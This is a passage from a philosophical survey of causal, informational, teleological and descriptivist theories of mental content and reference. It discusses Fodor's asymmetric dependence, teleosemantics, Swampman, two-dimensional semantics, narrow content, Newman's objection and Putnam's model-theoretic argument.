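given certain background conditions. Suppose HORSE occurs a hundred times, because of a horse on 95 occasions and because of a cow on a dark night on the other five, and that these frequencies reflect the probabilities. The probability of a horse given HORSE is 0.95, so HORSE does not indicate horses. The probability of a horse or a cow on a dark night is 1, so that is what it does indicate. Indication can never be false, and Dretske therefore needed to add something to get from indication to representation.

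Dretske appealed to learning to explain error. A teacher trains a child in good light until the child's mental symbol HORSE occurs in response to horses and nothing else. The training fixes what HORSE means, so if a cow triggers it later, the child is in error. Fodor objected that there is no clear moment when learning stops. He added that if a cow had wandered by on a dark night during the training, HORSE would have occurred then too, so one could equally well conclude that the child had learnt a symbol meaning "horse or cow on a dark night". The theory can't appeal to the teacher's intention to teach the child about horses, because that intention already has content, which is what the theory has to explain.

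Another way to exclude the cow is to count only what causes HORSE in normal conditions, as Dennis Stampe suggested in 1977. This deals well with darkness and drugs, but the question "What do jockeys ride?" also causes thoughts of horses in normal conditions, and HORSE doesn't refer to that question. Even if HORSE means horse in good light, we still need to explain why it means the same in the dark.

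Robert Rupert's 1999 proposal is more modest because it covers only natural kinds, such as animals and chemical substances. On his account, a symbol means the kind whose members trigger it most efficiently, that is, in the largest share of encounters. Suppose that over a lifetime a symbol occurs in four of six encounters with kind A, three of three with kind B and one of four with kind C. It then means B, although A has triggered it more often. The account gives the right meaning for HORSE, because horses trigger it in most conditions and cows trigger it only at night. But the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may make a small child think of pigs more reliably than a pig does, and the account would then imply that the child's symbol means the question.

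### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution was to ask which causes of a symbol depend on which. On his theory, a symbol S means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause S.
2. If anything other than an X actually causes S, its doing so depends on the fact that Xs cause S, and the dependence does not run the other way.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, so that if the connection between Xs and S broke, the other connections would break at once.

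It is a law that horses cause the mental symbol HORSE, so horses meet the first condition. If horses stopped causing HORSE, cows on dark nights would stop causing it too, because they do so only when the thinker mistakes them for horses. But if the thinker's night vision improved so that cows no longer caused HORSE, horses would still cause it. The connection with cows depends on the connection with horses and not the reverse, so HORSE means horse, and a thinker who has a HORSE thought in front of a cow is mistaken. The connection with the question "What do jockeys ride?" also depends on the one with horses, since the question makes people think of horses only because they have a symbol that responds to horses.

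Fodor's theory must also explain why HORSE doesn't have the disjunctive content "horse or cow on a dark night". The disjunctive law that horses or cows on dark nights cause HORSE depends on the law that horses cause it. If horses stopped causing HORSE, the disjunctive law would fail, but the disjunctive law could fail while horses alone went on causing HORSE. This argument is simplified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor gave two different accounts of how his theory avoids the problem.

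Fodor's requirement about timing rules out cases of conditioning. Pavlov's dog salivates at a bell only because it first salivated at food, but salivation does not mean food. The connection with food produced the connection with the bell, but Fodor requires the first connection to sustain the second now.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected that a well-placed electrode or a dose of a hallucinogen could produce the brain event HORSE whether or not horses could, so that connection does not depend on horses. Fodor's second condition concerns only what actually causes the symbol, so electrodes may not matter for a thinker who has never had one in her brain. But it would be strange if a single dose of a drug could deprive her of the concept of a horse.

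Adams, Aizawa and others also asked why the dependence should hold, that is, why cows would be able to set off a neural event only because horses can. The natural answer is that HORSE means horse and that people mistake cows for horses, but this uses meaning to explain the dependence, and Fodor wanted the dependence to explain meaning. He could reply that his theory requires only that the dependence exist, whatever explains it. This is a fair defence of the conditions, but it leaves open whether our own mental symbols satisfy them. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that Fodor cannot avoid this question by considering only hypothetical cases in which they do.

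Unlike a theory about particular causes, a theory about laws may apply to thoughts about unicorns, because a law could connect unicorns with UNICORN even though there are no unicorns. It does not help with thoughts about Vulcan, a planet that does not exist, because Vulcan would be an individual and laws connect properties. It also does not help with thoughts about addition, because the operation cannot cause anything. Fodor and Dretske can leave mathematics to another theory, because they offered sufficient conditions for content and did not claim that all content must arise in this way.

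### Functions and natural selection

Teleological theorists explain a symbol's content by its function. A column of mercury responds to both temperature and air pressure, so the same tube can serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge, and only its function determines which it is. An instrument gets its function from the people who make or use it, but Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander argued that natural selection can give the parts of an organism functions that no one intended.

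*Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) quotes Neander's 1991 definition of function. On this definition, a part's function is to do whatever parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and that led natural selection to favour the genes for that part. A heart's function is to pump blood because hearts that pumped blood kept their owners alive. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function, so a part can have a function it fails to perform.

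Suppose some rabbits have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make them freeze. Dogs overlook these rabbits more often, so the rabbits have more offspring, and in time nearly every rabbit has the neurons. The neurons' function is to register dogs. If a fox at an odd angle sets them off, they have failed to do what selection favoured them for, and the rabbit has represented a dog where there is none. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts it as an advantage of teleosemantics over other naturalistic theories that it can explain error and unreliable representation. Freezing at nothing does a rabbit little harm, but ignoring a dog may kill it, so the alarm could be false nine times in ten and still be worth having. On Dretske's definition, an alarm that unreliable would not even indicate dogs.

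Concepts such as that of a skyscraper are a challenge for accounts of content based on natural selection. Fodor thought it implausible that selection works on individual mental symbols, and brains do change a great deal during a lifetime and vary from one animal to another. Defenders of these accounts reply that not every function comes directly from evolution. In his later work, Dretske appealed to conditioning, in which an internal state comes to control behaviour because that behaviour was rewarded. This improves on his earlier account, which relied on a teacher, because conditioning doesn't require anyone to intend anything. Millikan held that a new item can derive its function from the mechanism that produces it. If evolution gave us a mechanism for forming symbols for the kinds of thing we meet, then the symbol it forms when we meet skyscrapers has the function of responding to skyscrapers.

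### The qua problem

A horse that causes the symbol HORSE is also a mammal, an animal and perhaps a large brown object. It causes the symbol by way of reflected light, a pattern on the retina and activity in the optic nerve. A causal theorist has to explain whether the horse causes the symbol as a horse, as a mammal or as the source of a certain pattern on the retina. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin for "as".

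Fodor's conditions can wrongly pick out an intermediate link in the causal chain as what a concept means. Suppose for simplicity that horses produce a single retinal pattern, which in turn produces the concept HORSE. If the pattern stopped producing HORSE, horses would stop causing HORSE too. But if horses came to look different, they would stop causing HORSE, while the old pattern would still cause it whenever something else produced that pattern. The conditions therefore imply that HORSE means the pattern.

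People recognise horses by many patterns, including how they look from different angles and how they sound. The connection between horses and HORSE would survive the loss of any one pattern, so HORSE does not mean that pattern. But each pattern would still produce HORSE if horses came to look different, so its connection with HORSE does not depend on the connection between horses and HORSE. None of these connections is therefore basic, and the theory gives HORSE no meaning.

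A teleological theorist has a better answer. Freezing helped rabbits survive by hiding them from dogs, and the retinal patterns that dogs caused were harmless in themselves. This is a reason to say that the rabbit's mental state represents the dog, rather than the retinal pattern or any other link in the causal chain between them.

Functions are less helpful in choosing between kinds. A frog snaps at flies but also at any small black dot, so the signal in its brain could mean that there is a fly or that there is a black dot. Frogs that snapped at black dots caught flies, so either reading fits the history of selection. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes this sort of indeterminacy as the main objection to teleological theories. Millikan looks at the systems that use a signal, which favours food, because the frog's stomach gains nothing from a dot that isn't edible.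 Neander, in her later work, looks at what the detector responds to, which favours something small, dark and moving.

The rabbits illustrate a further difficulty for Millikan's approach. Their neurons fire at anything that looks like a dog, but the rabbits survived because they avoided dogs, and avoiding harmless look-alikes made no difference. This suggests that the signal means "dog" rather than "thing that looks like a dog". But Nicholas Agar pointed out that avoiding dogs mattered because they are predators of a certain sort, so by the same reasoning the signal might mean "predator of that sort".

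As Artiga (2012) explains, Jesse Prinz held that a concept means X if it covaries with Xs as a matter of law and Xs were its "incipient cause", which is roughly what led the thinker to acquire it. The second condition helps to distinguish look-alikes. Oscar's concept of water would respond to XYZ as readily as to H2O, but he acquired it from H2O. The account does not settle whether a child's concept means horse or mammal, since the first horse the child meets is both.

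Some alternative referents are present whenever a horse or cow is. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan noted that the relations informational and teleological theorists appeal to hold between a mental state and cows, but also between that state and "cow stages", brief temporal slices of cows. No amount of further contact with cows could determine which of the two the state refers to.

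The most natural reply is that the thinker's own concepts help fix the reference. Putnam's speaker said "this *liquid* is called water", and somebody who introduces "horse" can have in mind "this kind of animal". That would rule out retinal patterns and temporal slices as the referent, and if she knows what sort of kind she wants, it may rule out mammals in general too. But then she relies partly on a description, and her concept of an animal must get its content from somewhere. A frog has no such concept, and it is probably best to accept that there is no fact about whether its signal means "fly" or "food", because nothing the frog does depends on the difference. This is harder to accept about people's thoughts, because people can ask whether something is a horse or only a temporal slice of one.

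### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning reduces him to ashes in a swamp while, by coincidence, an exact physical replica of him, Swampman, comes into being. Swampman behaves just as Davidson would have and seems to other people to have thoughts, but Davidson denied that it has any. He held that, in the basic cases, a person's words and thoughts are about the kinds of things that have caused that person to apply the words, and Swampman has no past in which anything caused it to apply them.

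The verdict follows from several of the theories above. No one passed the name "Feynman" to Swampman, so no chain connects him with Feynman. He has no learning period and no incipient causes. Natural selection did not shape his brain, so if functions depend on selection, nothing in his head has the function of registering horses. Fodor's three conditions give a different result, because they concern the laws that now govern a symbol, not its history. A horse would cause Swampman's HORSE, and a cow on a dark night would do so only because horses would. One version of the theory adds that some HORSEs must have been caused by horses, in which case Swampman's HORSE could not refer to horses until he had met one.

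Most people's first reaction is that Swampman has thoughts. He would answer questions, plan a route home and avoid the edge of the swamp, and the obvious explanation is that he has beliefs and desires. Davidson's verdict that he has no thoughts needs an argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Davidson did not give one. Even if Swampman cannot think about Feynman, he might think that something exists. The content of that thought may depend on its role in his reasoning, and it plays the same role in Davidson's.

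Teleological theorists can answer that our reactions to Swampman are not evidence about the nature of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the theories they usually offer "real nature theories". People can recognise water or beliefs without being experts on what they are. If so, Swampman may only seem to have beliefs, just as XYZ only seems to be water.

The comparison is only partly convincing. The structure of H2O explains how water behaves now, and XYZ has a different structure. Davidson's evolutionary history explains how he came to have the kind of brain he has, but the present state of that brain explains what he does next. Swampman's brain is in the same state, so a psychologist would need the same theory for both.

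How serious a problem Swampman poses for a teleological theory also depends on which functions the theory recognises. If functions can arise through learning, as Dretske held, Swampman could begin to acquire thoughts about the world as soon as his experience started to shape his behaviour. If they arise only through natural selection, he could behave like an ordinary person for decades without ever having a thought.

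## Descriptions that mention causes

The qua problem gives causal theorists a reason to let a thinker's own concepts help fix reference. Causal descriptivists go further and hold that descriptions fix reference, and that causal theorists have only discovered which descriptions do so. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis defined the view as descriptivism whose descriptions are "largely couched in causal terms", and he preferred it to a genuine causal theory. Fred Kroon defended it in 1987 and Frank Jackson in 1998. June Ku has since developed a related view, which she calls neo-descriptivism, into a formal theory named MetaEthical.AI.

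### From the chain to the description

In *Theories of Reference*, Raatikainen states the view in general form. A speaker associates a name N with the description "whatever stands in relation R to my present use of N", and N refers to the thing that fits this description. For R, descriptivists use the relation that causal theorists say fixes reference. If Kripke is right about names, the description is roughly "the thing at the origin of the chain by which I got this name".

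Such a description gives the right answer in the cases the classical theory gets wrong. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist has a description that fits one man, because only one man is at the origin of her chain. In the story about the stolen proof, the chain for "Gödel" leads to Gödel and not to Schmidt. Raatikainen adds the case of a speaker whose only belief about Columbus is that he was the first European in America. "The first European in America" fits some unknown Viking, but the speaker's chain leads to Columbus. The causal description also avoids the problem with "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'", because it doesn't mention a particular teacher and so the speaker need not remember who taught her the name.

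Causal descriptivists must word the description carefully, because the simple version makes "Madagascar" refer to part of the African mainland. They can add Devitt's correction, which also counts later ties between a name and an object. They can do the same with any other amendment to the causal theory, so the two theories will assign the same referents to names as long as speakers really have the descriptions.

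Lewis preferred causal descriptions to the causal relation itself because he thought the causal theory works less consistently than its supporters believe. Sometimes an ordinary description does better, and sometimes causal and descriptive considerations conflict. A causal description can also be part of a cluster of descriptions. For Lewis, part of what fixes "beech tree" might be that beeches are the source, in a certain way, of his uses of the term, and another part might be that they are trees. The referent need not fit the cluster perfectly if it fits better than anything else, and if two candidates fit equally well, the term refers indeterminately to both.

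"Phlogiston" shows why combining causal and descriptive conditions on reference can be useful. Early chemists used the word for a substance they thought burning things gave off. If the word referred to whatever actually plays a part in combustion, it would refer to oxygen, and the chemists would have been right that phlogiston exists. If the referent must also be given off by burning things in the way the theory required, the word refers to nothing, which is what we now say.

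Causal theorists have also moved towards such mixtures. Raatikainen describes an account of natural-kind words by Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher, in which people notice several properties that regularly occur together and guess that one hidden structure helps to cause them all. They also have in mind a range of samples and a range of foils, which are things the word should not cover. The word refers to whatever shares the structure, or possibly to nothing if the guess is wrong. Raatikainen counts this as a refinement of the causal theory, because only the people who introduce the word need the description. Descriptivists think later users need one too, which is the main remaining disagreement between the two sides.

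### Experiences that represent their own causes

A description that mentions a chain of earlier uses cannot help the person who starts the chain. Somebody who names a ship "Titanic" has no earlier uses of the name to mention. But she can usually see the ship, and John Searle's account of perception in his 1983 book *Intentionality* suggests how she could single it out.

Searle held that a visual experience has a content, which can match the world or fail to. If Anna seems to see a yellow station wagon, her experience matches the world only if:

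1. There is a yellow station wagon in front of her.
2. Its being there is causing this very experience.

The second condition makes the content refer to the experience itself. To see why Searle wanted it, suppose a surgeon produces the experience with an electrode while a yellow station wagon happens to be in front of Anna. There is a car where there seems to be one, but she does not see it. Searle can explain this, because the car is not causing her experience. The second condition also determines which car she sees, since an identical one in the next street has no effect on her.

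Searle used the same idea against Putnam. Oscar can use "water" for whatever has the same structure as the stuff that causes *this* experience. His twin on Twin Earth can do the same, but the twin's experience is a different one with a different cause, so the two men refer to different liquids. Searle concluded that meanings are in the head. Putnam could accept most of this, because two men who are alike inside still refer to different things.

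Babies and cats see cars too, although they presumably have no concept of an experience or of a cause. Searle answered that an experience does not represent itself in the way it represents a car, and that the perceiver need not think about the causal condition. This makes the account more believable for cats. But if a cat meets the condition without representing it in any ordinary sense, a causal theorist can also accept the condition as part of her theory of what seeing is.

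### Considering a world as actual

Indexical words such as "this" and "my" let duplicates share a description but refer to different things. Two-dimensional semantics, which David Chalmers and Jackson developed, makes this idea precise.

Suppose the description for "water" is "the watery stuff around here", where watery stuff is the clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain and fills lakes and rivers. Kripke's modal argument seems to rule this out as the meaning of "water", because some other liquid could have filled the lakes without being water. Chalmers and Jackson reply that the argument concerns only the word's secondary intension, which we evaluate by considering other worlds as counterfactual. We evaluate its primary intension by considering each world as actual, which means supposing that our own world turns out to be like it.

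The table shows what three expressions refer to, depending on which of two worlds is actual. In the H2O world, the watery stuff in the lakes is H2O, and a laboratory flask holds XYZ. In the XYZ world, the lakes hold XYZ and the flask holds H2O.

| World considered as actual | World where we look for the referent | "water" | "watery stuff" | "H2O" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O world | H2O world | H2O | H2O | H2O |
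| H2O world | XYZ world | H2O | XYZ | H2O |
| XYZ world | H2O world | XYZ | H2O | H2O |
| XYZ world | XYZ world | XYZ | XYZ | H2O |

Let f(w, v) be what "water" refers to in world v if w is the actual world, and let @ stand for the world that really is actual. The two intensions of "water" are then:

- primary intension: w ↦ f(w, w)
- secondary intension: v ↦ f(@, v)

We find the primary intension by reading the rows in which both worlds are the same. It picks out H2O in the H2O world and XYZ in the XYZ world. We find the secondary intension by keeping the actual world fixed. Our world is the H2O world, so we read the first two rows and get H2O both times. "Water" therefore has the same primary intension as "watery stuff" and the same secondary intension as "H2O".

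In *Why We Need A-Intensions*, Jackson (2004) argues that what people tell one another with a sentence is given by its primary intension, which he calls its A-intension ("A" for "actual"). "There is water" and "There is H2O" are true in the same counterfactual worlds. But people told one another where to find water long before Lavoisier, and Jackson finds it unattractive to suppose they were passing on information about H2O. If they had been, that water is H2O would not have been a discovery.

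The table also gives one explanation of how "Water is H2O" can be necessary although nobody could know it without investigation. The sentence is true in both worlds considered as counterfactual, but false if the XYZ world turns out to be actual. On this two-dimensional account, one intension is necessary and the other is what we have to investigate. Scott Soames defends Kripke's different explanation in *Substance and Significance* (2023). For Soames, a single proposition can be both necessary and knowable only through experience, as when a name rigidly designates a thing and we discover one of that thing's essential properties. The disagreement is largely about which intension, if either, a person believes when she believes that water is H2O.

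In Putnam's story, Earth and Twin Earth are in the same universe, so specifying a possible world is not enough to determine which liquid is "around here". Chalmers therefore uses centred worlds, worlds with a person and a time marked in them. Oscar and his twin share a primary intension, which picks out H2O when Oscar is at the centre and XYZ when his twin is. Jackson (2006) claims on similar grounds, in *Seminar four*, that Twin Earth does not support the view that content is wide at all.

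All this assumes that speakers associate a suitable property with "water". Jackson allows that they may have no words for the property, and that it may be vague or vary from person to person. To argue that there must be such a property, he compares words with the flags that ships once flew to report disease. A yellow flag could warn a harbourmaster of yellow fever only because he knew what it stood for. Similarly, Jackson thinks, people can use words to pass on information only if they know which properties go with which words. Laurence and Margolis (2003), in *Concepts and Conceptual Analysis*, reject his account of linguistic understanding, along with the rest of his case for analysing concepts in this way.

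Raatikainen points out that water is also an unusually favourable example, because everybody knows so much about it. He imagines medieval peasants in northern Europe whose priest reads to them about spikenard from the Song of Songs. They may not know whether spikenard is an animal, a plant or a metal, yet they can apparently ask the priest about it. They have no description like "watery stuff" to rely on. They could use a description that mentions the priest's word, but then what they say is partly about a word. Jackson accepts this result in *What Are Proper Names for?*, using the example of a man who has picked up the word "quark" from physicists without learning what quarks are. On Jackson's view, when the man says "There are quarks", he claims only that there are things physicists call "quarks", so he does not say what the physicists say. That seems right about how little he knows, but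 it is harder to accept that he would not be contradicting a physicist who denied that there are quarks.

### Does psychology need narrow content?

A primary intension is a candidate for narrow content, because Oscar and his twin share it. The main reason for wanting some such content comes from psychology. When Oscar is thirsty, he walks to the tap and fills a glass, and so does his twin. In the 1980s, Fodor and McGinn argued that a science of behaviour should explain both men in the same way. The argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews along with the replies to it, can take this form:

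1. The immediate causes of behaviour are inside the body. A lake can affect what Oscar does only by affecting his nervous system.
2. Oscar and his twin are alike inside, so their mental states have the same power to cause behaviour.
3. Psychologists should classify mental states by their power to cause behaviour.
4. So psychologists should give the two men's states the same content, and wide content, which differs between them, is not what they need.

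Fodor illustrated the point about classification with a coin. He could call every particle in the universe an "H-particle" when his coin was heads up and a "T-particle" when it was tails up. Turning the coin over would then reclassify every particle, but no physicist would care, because it would not change what any particle does. He thought that replacing H2O with XYZ on a distant planet was similar.

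Burge agreed that the causes of behaviour are local but denied that we must classify them without mentioning anything outside the body. Scientists often classify a local cause by its relations to other things. A heart makes blood flow by its own contractions, but it counts as a heart because of its place in a circulatory system. An organ of the same shape that pumped waste in some other creature would not be a heart. Burge also argued that when psychologists describe an early stage of visual processing as representing edges or depth, they base the description on what normally produces such states in our surroundings. Robert van Gulick and Robert Wilson also defended classification by distant objects.

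Christopher Peacocke and Timothy Williamson went further and argued that relations to the environment can themselves help explain behaviour. In Williamson's example, a burglar spends all night ransacking a house because he knows there is a diamond in it. If he had merely believed this, and only because he thought the diamond was under the bed, he would have left after finding nothing there. Knowing is a wide state, since nobody can know that there is a diamond in a house where there is none.

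Fodor and Chalmers replied that the connection between wide content and behaviour is usually conceptual and not causal. Oscar fetches water and his twin does not, but this difference follows from how we use "water" to describe what they do, and it does not help predict how their arms will move. The reply works well against Twin Earth cases but less well against the burglar, because whether he knows about the diamond predicts well how long he will search. An internalist can still say that his evidence causes him to keep searching, and that an exact duplicate with the same evidence would search just as long in a house with no diamond.

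The argument shows that narrow content helps explain why duplicates move in the same way, but not that psychologists should give up wide content. Psychologists often want to explain an action together with its result, such as why Oscar regularly ends up with H2O in his glass, and that explanation includes his relation to H2O.

### Whether narrow content is content

Fodor proposed that narrow content is a function from contexts to wide contents. Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block objected that narrow content would be of little use if it did not represent anything. Such a function is neither true nor false, so they doubted that it was content at all. Primary intensions have an advantage here because they can be true or false at a centred world. "Water quenches thirst", as Oscar and his twin both use it, is true at a centred world considered as actual if the watery stuff around the person at the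 centre quenches thirst.

A different worry is that the words in the description may themselves depend on the environment for their meaning. Fodor had suggested that the narrow content of "water is wet" is roughly that all the drinkable, transparent stuff one can sail on is wet. Ernest Lepore and Barry Loewer pointed out that someone could tell a new Twin Earth story about the word "wet". If "wet" or "liquid" has wide content, a description containing it does not give narrow content. Sarah Sawyer argues that Chalmers needs words whose meaning doesn't depend on the environment, and that no such words are available.

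Chalmers answers that a thinker does not have to put her primary intension into words, but only has to be able to work out what her word refers to if she is given enough information about the world. Putnam could not tell elms from beeches, but if somebody told him everything about the trees and how botanists use the two words, he could say which trees were elms. Alex Byrne and James Pryor doubt that speakers have the substantive identifying knowledge that the view seems to require, and Chalmers replies that the ability is enough. This is a good defence of the claim that Putnam has the ability, but it leaves Sawyer's question open. Putnam has to receive the information in some vocabulary, and we can ask what gives that vocabulary its meaning.

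van der Gaast makes narrow content the foundation of descriptivism. He argues that the meaning of a sentence is the thought that people use it to express. Thoughts, on his view, are internal states that we distinguish by their causal relations to the environment and behaviour, and they have narrow contents that descriptive sentences capture best. So descriptive sentences also capture the meanings of the sentences we speak. What a thought refers to is then a contingent fact about it, and whether we count it as being about a particular object depends on our own context when we describe it.

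*In Defense of Semantic Externalism* (Raatikainen 2020) argues that, in any case, causal descriptions cannot rescue internalism. Raatikainen uses Williamson's definition, on which a state is narrow only if exact internal duplicates always share it. Suppose Oscar and his twin, an exact internal duplicate on Twin Earth, both associate "Aristotle" with "the person at the origin of my use of this name". Oscar's thought is about our Aristotle, while his twin's is about a philosopher there. Raatikainen concludes that their states differ and so are not narrow.

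The example refutes the view that narrow states alone settle reference, but Jackson and Chalmers do not need that view. The two men in the example can both have the description, which is a narrow state by Williamson's definition, even if it picks out a different thing for each of them.

### Is the description idle?

A description such as "the thing to which 'Gödel' refers" presupposes the relation it is supposed to explain. A causal descriptivist can try to avoid this circularity by describing the causal chain without using the word "refers". This is not easy, because Kripke's chain includes speakers' intentions to preserve reference. According to Lewis, Kripke grudgingly admitted that causal descriptivism succeeds wherever the causal theory does, but doubted that either has a non-circular version. The circularity is therefore no reason to prefer the causal theory.

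Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny raise an objection that does favour the causal theory. The descriptivist concedes that the name stands in relation R to its bearer. Devitt and Sterelny argue that R is then enough to explain why the name refers to that bearer, and that a description of R in the speaker's mind adds nothing to the explanation.

Jackson's answer starts from Kripke's concession that a speaker can decide to use "Gödel" for whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If she sticks to this, she refers to Schmidt in the story about the stolen proof. Jackson concludes that we have implicitly chosen not to use the name that way. One can add that the chain from Gödel to the speaker may be the same whichever choice she makes, so the chain alone does not determine the referent. A causal theorist can respond that the speaker has introduced a new name by description, much as Kripke did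 with his aardvark, and that people may have a practice of passing on names without having a description of it in mind. Speakers' choices clearly affect which relation determines reference, but this does not show that speakers represent that relation.

Causal descriptivism is also a worse account of meaning than the classical theory. Raatikainen observes that "Köln" and "Cologne" seem to mean the same, and so do "woodchuck" and "groundhog". But "the thing at the origin of my use of 'Köln'" differs in meaning from "the thing at the origin of my use of 'Cologne'". Kroon and Jackson reply that their descriptions only fix reference. Raatikainen argues that they then lose the solution to Frege's puzzle that made descriptions attractive, a loss Kroon accepts.

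The drawback may be smaller than it looks. A traveller who has heard both "Köln" and "Cologne" may not realise that they name one city, so "Köln is Cologne" is news to her, just as "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was news to astronomers. The different descriptions she associates with the names explain why the sentence is news to her, but not why "Cologne" is the right translation of "Köln", so it is probably a mistake to expect one notion of meaning to explain both.

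### Speakers without a theory of reference

Devitt and Sterelny also find the view psychologically implausible. If the description must state R correctly, every competent speaker needs a complete and correct theory of reference, and it is doubtful that anyone has one.

Jackson replies that the knowledge is tacit, like a speaker's knowledge of grammar. On his view, the description that goes with "Gödel" is the pattern that separates cases in which somebody would count as Gödel from cases in which he would not. He says "property theory" would have been a better name for the description theory, since it doesn't matter whether there are words for the pattern. Tacit knowledge explains how philosophers can refine R by thinking up new cases. People who have never heard of multiple ties between a name and an object still agree that "Madagascar" now names the island.

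The survey results make this harder to maintain. Jackson relies on widespread agreement that Schmidt is not the referent of "Gödel", but even Western participants were divided on this. Many participants may have misread the question. If they did not, a descriptivist who equates the description with a disposition to judge cases may have to say that those who disagree with Kripke use the name differently.

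It is also unclear what tacit knowledge is. A cyclist stays upright in accordance with laws of mechanics she could not state, and we do not usually say that she has a description of those laws. If tacit knowledge of R is only a disposition to apply names in a certain pattern, a causal theorist can accept that people have it and still deny that descriptions explain anything. If it is an internal representation of R that guides people's judgements, it would vindicate the descriptivist. But that is an empirical hypothesis about the mind, and people's ability to judge cases does not establish it.

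Small children use names before they can say anything about how names work. The appeal to tacit knowledge may cover them, since they also follow rules of grammar that they cannot state, but it doesn't cover animals that don't use names. Pettit (2004) grants that a dog presumably has thoughts that represent things, and that somebody has to explain how its mental states get their contents. He adds that the same explanation presumably holds for us at some level, and then restricts his own discussion to language. A causal descriptivist can do the same, but then her theory covers only words and the thoughts of people who have words, and leaves open what makes a dog's thought about its dinner a thought about dinner.

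Even for words, the description must be made up of terms that already have content. Lewis gave the example of a detective who introduces "Jack the Ripper" and "Jill the Slasher" as names for the couple who committed certain murders. The new names can get their referents from the rest of the detective's theory because "murder" and the other old words already have theirs. Lewis called this kind of descriptivism "disappointingly modest" because it explains only how to get more reference when we already have some. The same limit applies to a description that mentions causes, because "cause" and "chain" must already have content too.

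## Why structure alone does not fix reference, and what a causal model adds

A descriptivist needs fewer words that are already understood if she introduces many new terms together. Lewis's detective described Jack the Ripper partly by his relation to Jill the Slasher, so each name helped to fix the reference of the other. If this works for two names, it might work for all the terms of a scientific theory, or even for all of a thinker's concepts. The descriptivist hopes that the theory's structure, the pattern of relations among its terms, fits only one set of things in the world.

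### Ramsey sentences

The philosopher Frank Ramsey devised a way to write down what a theory's structure requires of the world. Divide the vocabulary into old terms O₁, …, Oₙ, which already refer, and new terms T₁, …, Tₘ. Then replace each new term with a variable and claim that something satisfies the result:

Θ(O₁, …, Oₙ; T₁, …, Tₘ) becomes ∃X₁ … ∃Xₘ Θ(O₁, …, Oₙ; X₁, …, Xₘ)

Suppose "has a fever" is an old term, F, and V is a new term for carrying a certain virus. According to the theory, Anna carries the virus and whoever carries it has a fever. The theory and its Ramsey sentence are:

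- V(Anna) ∧ ∀x (V(x) → F(x))
- ∃X (X(Anna) ∧ ∀x (X(x) → F(x)))

The Ramsey sentence contains no word for the virus. It requires only that Anna have some property that nobody without a fever has. If exactly one property met this requirement, V could refer to it. But if Anna has a fever, the property of being Anna meets it. So the Ramsey sentence is true whenever Anna has a fever, even if there are no viruses.

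A real theory has many more clauses, but the mathematician Max Newman argued in 1928 that they cannot exclude such silly candidates.

### Newman's objection

Newman was criticizing Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*, published the year before. Russell held that we know what our own perceptions are like, but know only the structure of the physical events behind them. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, interpret him as holding that the Ramsey sentence is the proper statement of scientific knowledge. Newman objected that any collection of things has any structure you like, provided the collection contains the right number of things.

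Suppose a physicist claims that one of four particles attracts each of the other three, which do not attract one another. If we know only structure, we know only that some relation R connects one of the four to each of the others and connects no other pair. A spoon, a cloud, a sneeze and Big Ben also have this structure if we let R hold between the spoon and each of the other three, and between nothing else. Requiring R to hold among the particles themselves doesn't help, because four relations among them have this shape, one for each choice of the particle in the middle.

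Newman had an answer to the objection that R is just an arbitrary list of pairs, whereas attraction is a real relation. If we label the spoon with the Latin letter *a* and the other three things with the Greek letters α, β and γ, then "has a label from a different alphabet" is an ordinary relation that holds between exactly the same pairs. Russell would have to say that attraction is a more important relation than this one. But he claimed to know nothing about physical relations except their structure, so he had no basis for comparing their importance.

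Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman, writing that his claim was "either false or trivial" and that he had not really meant it. He had always assumed that events we perceive can overlap in space and time with events we do not perceive. We know the relation of overlap from experience, so this assumption connects the theory to the world, but it also makes our knowledge no longer purely structural.

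Zahar (2004) defends the structural view, arguing that the charge of triviality ignores the central role of observation in science. Observation gives a Ramsey sentence some content, as Anna's fever does in the example, but Demopoulos and Friedman's version of the objection allows for this. If a theory is consistent, everything it implies about observations is true, and the world contains enough things, then its Ramsey sentence is true. Two theories that agree about all observations would then be equally true, whatever else they imply.

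*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* offers another reading of Russell, on which we know the particular structure of the relations between physical objects but not which objects they are. That knowledge would be far from trivial. Still, someone who knows a structure without knowing which objects have it does not know what the theory's terms refer to.

### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

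Russell let words for perceptions keep their referents. In the late 1970s, Putnam considered a thinker who tries to fix the reference of all her words at once by intending them to refer to whatever makes her whole theory true. Lewis calls this global descriptivism.

The simplest version of Putnam's argument swaps the objects that words refer to. PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* illustrates it with cats and cherries. Let p be a rule that pairs each object with an object, possibly itself, so that no two objects share a partner and none is left over. Under the new interpretation, a name of x becomes a name of p(x), a predicate that applied to x applies to p(x), and a relation that held between x and y holds between p(x) and p(y). Suppose the world contains only Felix the cat, a mat, a cherry and a bowl, and that p swaps Felix with the cherry and leaves the rest alone.

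| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | Felix | the cherry |
| "is a cat" | applies to Felix | applies to the cherry |
| "is on" | relates Felix to the mat | relates the cherry to the mat |
| "is in" | relates the cherry to the bowl | relates Felix to the bowl |

"Felix is on the mat" is true on both interpretations. On the new one, "is on" no longer stands for being on something, so the sentence can be true even though the cherry is in the bowl. The same reasoning applies to every sentence, because "cat" applies to p(Felix) on the new interpretation if and only if it applied to Felix on the old one. The truth of the whole theory therefore gives no reason to prefer one interpretation to the other.

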